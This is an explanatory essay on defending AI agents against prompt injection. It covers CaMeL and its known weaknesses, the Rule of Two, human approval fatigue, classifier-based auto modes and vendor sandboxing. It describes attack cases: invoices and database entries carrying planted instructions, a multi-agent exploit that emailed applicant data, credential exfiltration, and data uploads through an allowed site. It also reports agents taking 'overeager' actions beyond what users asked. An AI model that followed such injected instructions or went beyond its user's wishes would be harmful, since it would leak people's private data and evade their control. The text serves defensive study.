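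Making attacks unprofitable can require a very low success rate. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, an attacker who keeps trying pays c ÷ p on average for one success. At one cent per attempt and a success rate of one in 10,000, a bypass costs about $100. If it lets the attacker steal $5,000 from an office, the defenders have to push the success rate below one in 500,000 for the attack to lose money on average. If the same bypass lets the attacker steal that amount from each of a thousand offices with the same guard, the rate has to fall below one in 500 million. Vassilev makes a similar point about ordinary software, where a weakness found in one company's system soon leads to attacks on others that share it.

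The calculation assumes that the chance of success stays the same on every attempt. An attacker who learns from each reply will usually do better. The UK AI Security Institute got past two leading classifiers for a few hundred dollars each, not counting months of development. Defenders can make attacks more expensive by updating their guards, because a prompt that worked on the old version may fail on the new one.

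Also, making attacks expensive deters only attackers who care about the expense. A government that wants a particular file may spend far more than a thief could earn from it. For a target like that, the last of Vassilev's recommendations, limiting the damage, matters most because it helps no matter how much the attacker has spent.

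## Limiting what a deceived model can do

Designers can limit the damage from attacks by assuming that a model will sometimes follow hostile text and using ordinary software outside the model to restrict what it can do. For example, the software might let the email assistant write only to addresses in the company directory. This restriction still applies when an attacker finds wording that a detector doesn't recognise.

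### A program written before any model reads the mail

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in a 2025 Google DeepMind paper. It extends a design from Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), which divides the work between two language models. The planning model can use tools but never receives outside text, which goes instead to a reading model that has no tools. CaMeL adds an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out the planning model's steps and records where each piece of data came from.

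Suppose the employee again asks the email assistant to forward last week's unpaid invoices to accounts. With CaMeL, it would work roughly like this:

1. The planning model receives the request and a description of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that finds last week's invoices, asks the reading model whether each one is unpaid, and forwards the unpaid ones to the accounts address in the company directory.
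2. The interpreter runs the search and stores the invoices. It labels each one with its source and with the people who may read it.
3. The reading model receives an invoice and must answer "paid" or "unpaid". The interpreter gives the answer the same labels as the invoice, because the answer depends on it.
4. Before each email, the interpreter checks the company's policy for the email tool. The address came from the directory and the accounts staff may read invoices, so the email goes out.

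If one invoice contains a request for last month's customer emails, only the reading model receives it. That model can't search the mailbox or send anything, and the program has no step that collects customer emails. The sender can at most cause a wrong answer about whether the invoice is unpaid.

The labels matter when an address comes from outside text. For example, the employee might ask the system to send a reminder to a supplier whose address is in its latest email. The planning model can't read that email, so its program has the reading model extract the address, and a hostile email can make the reading model return the attacker's address instead. The program is correct, but the reminder goes to the attacker. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits the CaMeL researchers with finding this flaw in his earlier design.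 In CaMeL, the extracted address carries the email's label, so the policy can require the interpreter to ask the employee before sending anything to that address, unless it is already trusted.

### What CaMeL guarantees

The first guarantee covers control flow, meaning which tools the system uses and in what order. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines it to mean that the system can only follow a program determined by the user's request and other trusted information. Outside text may decide which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new one.

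The second guarantee limits the flow of labelled data, because the interpreter blocks any action that the policy forbids for data with those labels. The guarantee is only as good as the policy, which somebody has to write and keep up to date. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaMeLoT* that CaMeL checks each action only as it happens, so they add a check of the whole plan before it runs.

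Neither guarantee ensures that a document is accurate. If a supplier states the wrong total in an invoice, the reading model may put that total in a summary, and the employee may believe it. The label shows who supplied the figure but doesn't show whether it is correct.

An attacker can also exploit the choice between branches in a plan. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, applied the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planning model can't see the screen, so it has to write a branch for everything that might appear there. Its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks. Attackers could not add an action, but they could disguise part of a web page so that the reading model misreported it and the program followed a branch that led to the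 attacker's site. The researchers tried two extra checks, one against the page's code and one by a second model, but attacks got past both. A policy is little help because the position of a click doesn't show what the click will do.

Labels can also miss leaks. Suppose a program reads a salary and sends one message if it is above $50,000 and another if it isn't. The recipient learns something about the salary even though neither message contains it. Garby, Gordon and Sands note in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) that the confidentiality guarantee of FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft, doesn't cover leaks of this kind. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL's interpreter misses some of these leaks. The argument for CaMeL's guarantees assumes that the interpreter tracks every dependency, but the existing interpreter does not.

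### When every agent has CaMeL but the system is still open to attack

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that the first guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if each uses CaMeL. In their demonstration, an orchestrator had one agent fetch data on job applicants from a database and another send a summary to a colleague. Someone had planted an instruction in the database. The first agent and the orchestrator both treated the data as untrusted. But the orchestrator put the summary into its written request to the second agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user. The planning model added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

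The researchers' fix gives each agent separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter keeps anything derived from a tool's output out of the instruction channel. They tested both versions on a multi-agent form of AgentDojo, with 949 attacked tasks for each model and set-up. The table gives the share of these tasks on which the attack succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL with separate channels |
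|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any help, but this doesn't show that newer models no longer need CaMeL, because the attacks were the benchmark's own and not adaptive. The researchers warn against treating the result as evidence of general robustness. Flash Lite's low rate of successful attacks probably has more to do with its limited ability, since it completed only 28% of the harmless tasks. The case for CaMeL rests mainly on the argument about what outside text can reach, which also applies to attacks nobody has tried yet. The test is a useful check that the software meets the assumptions of that argument.

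### What it costs in unfinished tasks

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of an undefended system. Outside tests have been less favourable. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports an adapted run in which none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. The paper's own system completed 59. These results depend heavily on the model and the set-up. With no defence, the five models that Peters-Gill and colleagues used completed between 23% and 89% of the same 97 tasks. CaMeL also needs an exact description of what each tool returns, because the planning model has to write code for data it will never see.

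Comparing the same models with and without CaMeL gives a better idea of how much it reduces performance. On 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about managing industrial equipment, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points. The separate channels lowered the success rate by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two.

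Most of the failures happened because the program was fixed before the data arrived. If an invoice refers to a credit note in another email, an ordinary agent can find it, but a CaMeL program can do so only if the planning model included that step when it wrote the program.

The defence reduces performance more for agents that work from the screen. Foerster and colleagues report that their version kept up to 57% of a leading agent's performance, but this counts a task as solved if any of five plans worked. With one plan per task, it kept 28%.

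### Least privilege and the Rule of Two

A much simpler way for companies to limit damage is the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task requires. An assistant that forwards last week's invoices needs to read those invoices and write to the accounts department. If it can do nothing else, an invoice containing malicious instructions can at worst make it send that department the wrong documents.

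Companies tend to grant permissions once, for everything an assistant might do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't determine which actions are authorised, which is the confused deputy problem again. Permissions are also coarse. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a system that allows outgoing email, where an attacker can still use an injection to send out private data in a plausible message. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) proposes having the database itself enforce rules about data flow, whichever agent makes the request.

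Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a rule that designers can apply without new software. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

- It processes text that an outsider may have written.
- It can access private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

The email assistant has all three properties. Its designers could let it read mail only from trusted senders, deny it access to private data, or have it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. If a task needs all three, Meta recommends having a person supervise it or using another reliable check.

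The rule's categories are hard to keep separate. For example, a trusted colleague may forward a stranger's email, which brings outside text into a session that was supposed to have none. An agent's memory causes a similar problem. Anthropic warns that an injection saved there comes back every time the agent starts, so opening a new session doesn't remove it. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and acknowledges that designs that follow it can still fail, for instance when a user confirms a warning without thinking.

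CaMeL can allow all three properties in one task because it tracks individual pieces of data instead of restricting the whole session. This makes the system more complicated, and someone has to configure it.

### Why people approve almost everything

All these designs rely on human approval at some point, and people get tired of giving it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users reject only 3% of these requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off.

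According to Hyrax's summary of Anthropic's results, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 commands known to be dangerous, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Such a test is better evidence of carelessness than a high approval rate, because most requests are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve those too.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them, so they may pay more attention to one important question than to many small ones. But they may reject a plan because they want the work done differently, not because they have noticed a danger. Still, a system that writes its whole program in advance, as CaMeL does, could show it to the user once instead of asking at every step.

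Anthropic's solution is auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks commands in the user's place. It stopped 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Willison accepts that this is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11% still get through.

Anthropic earlier reported that auto mode missed 17% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent goes further than its user wanted, and blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. According to gu-log (2026), the 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The classifier's second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the share of simulated data thefts that got through from 1.8% to 5.7%.

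An independent test described in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* found that auto mode missed 81% of risky actions. The testers had deliberately made the instructions ambiguous, and more than a third of the actions never reached the classifier, so the 81% and the 17% measure different things. Neither figure measures how often auto mode would fail on a company's own work.

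The evidence on prompt injection also changed quickly. In a test that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The attempts covered only 72 scenarios, and even if these were a random sample of real ones, attacks could still succeed in about 4% of scenarios. In August the security researcher Rehberger published an attack on Opus 5, one of the three models. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that it worked in three or four of every five runs, depending on the version. The total of 15 runs is too small to give a reliable success rate, but one working attack shows that the July result did not guarantee safety.

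### How Anthropic contains Claude

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering report from May 2026, explains why the company doesn't rely on the model or a classifier alone. On a benchmark from Gray Swan, about 0.1% of single injection attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7. After 100 adaptive attempts, the rate was 5% to 6%.

If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be:

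1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

The measured rate is lower, although attackers who adapt ought to do better than those who repeat the same attempt. One likely reason is that some scenarios are harder to attack than others, as in the tests of Opus 4.6. Suppose 92% of scenarios resist every attempt, and each attempt on the other 8% succeeds 1.25% of the time. The average success rate for a single attempt is 0.1%, but attacks succeed within 100 attempts in only 5.7% of scenarios. Rounding could also explain the gap, because a rate given as 0.1% could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.15%, which would give 4.9% to 13.9% after 100 independent attempts. The two figures may also come from different attacks.

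Since some attacks still succeed, Anthropic also limits what the model can do, in ways that differ by product. Its chat service runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, without access to the user's files. Claude Code runs on a developer's computer, in a sandbox that lets it change files only in the project folder and blocks network access by default. The sandbox reduced approval requests by 84%, since the agent no longer has to ask about actions that can't do much harm. Claude Cowork is for office workers, who can't be expected to judge technical commands. It runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can reach only the folder the user has selected. Passwords stay outside the machine, so the code inside can't reveal them.

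The report is a vendor's account of its own products, but it is unusually informative about what went wrong. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine instructions with one to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent sent them in 24 of 25 runs. A classifier had nothing unusual to detect, because the instruction came from the user. CaMeL's planning model would have treated the instruction as trusted for the same reason, although a policy against sending credentials outside could have blocked the transfer. Anthropic concludes that only limits on network access and on which files the agent can read would have worked.

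The second case involved Cowork, whose network filter allowed traffic only to a short list of approved sites, including Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to work. An outside researcher showed that a hostile file could make Claude upload the user's documents to the attacker's account on that service. The filter checked which site the data was going to, but not whose account would receive it. Microsoft had made much the same mistake in EchoLeak, where an approved Teams service passed data on to the attacker's server. Anthropic's fix lets through only requests that carry the virtual machine's own access token.

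In three other cases, Claude Code processed settings from a downloaded project before asking the user whether to trust the project, so an attacker's code could run first. Anthropic found that the parts it had built itself failed, but well-tested parts such as the virtual machine did not. Isolation also prevented customers' security software from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine.

### Which tasks need the strict design

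The main objection to these defences is that people want agents because agents can deal with the unexpected. If an employee asks the assistant to do whatever the building manager's email says, a planning model that can't read the email can't plan the task. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere who say their designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks, and who consider the added security worth the loss.

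Defenders of strict designs can reply that few tasks need the full protection. An assistant that summarises a newsletter can do much less harm than one that pays a supplier. Suppose 30% of an office's requests involve sending something outside or spending money, and only those run under CaMeL. If CaMeL lowers the success rate on those requests by 21.6 percentage points, as it did on average in the equipment tests, the office's overall success rate falls by about 6.5 points. With the strongest models, it falls by about 4 points. This assumes that risky requests are no harder to plan than others, which may not be true.

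According to Resilient Cyber, Anthropic similarly warns that people should still check carefully what an agent does to critical infrastructure, even with auto mode. In the example of the building manager's email, the assistant could read the message freely and propose steps, then wait for the employee to approve any that reach outside the company.

The reply is sound as long as the designers know which actions are risky, which is harder than it seems. Even displaying an answer can leak data. In EchoLeak, the program that displayed the answer sent the data out when it fetched an image. An assistant that only summarises still needs a display that fetches nothing from outside.

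The system also has to choose between strict and loose treatment based on the employee's request or a fixed rule, before it reads any outside text. If the planning model could switch to the looser treatment after reading an invoice, the sender could include an instruction to switch in the invoice.
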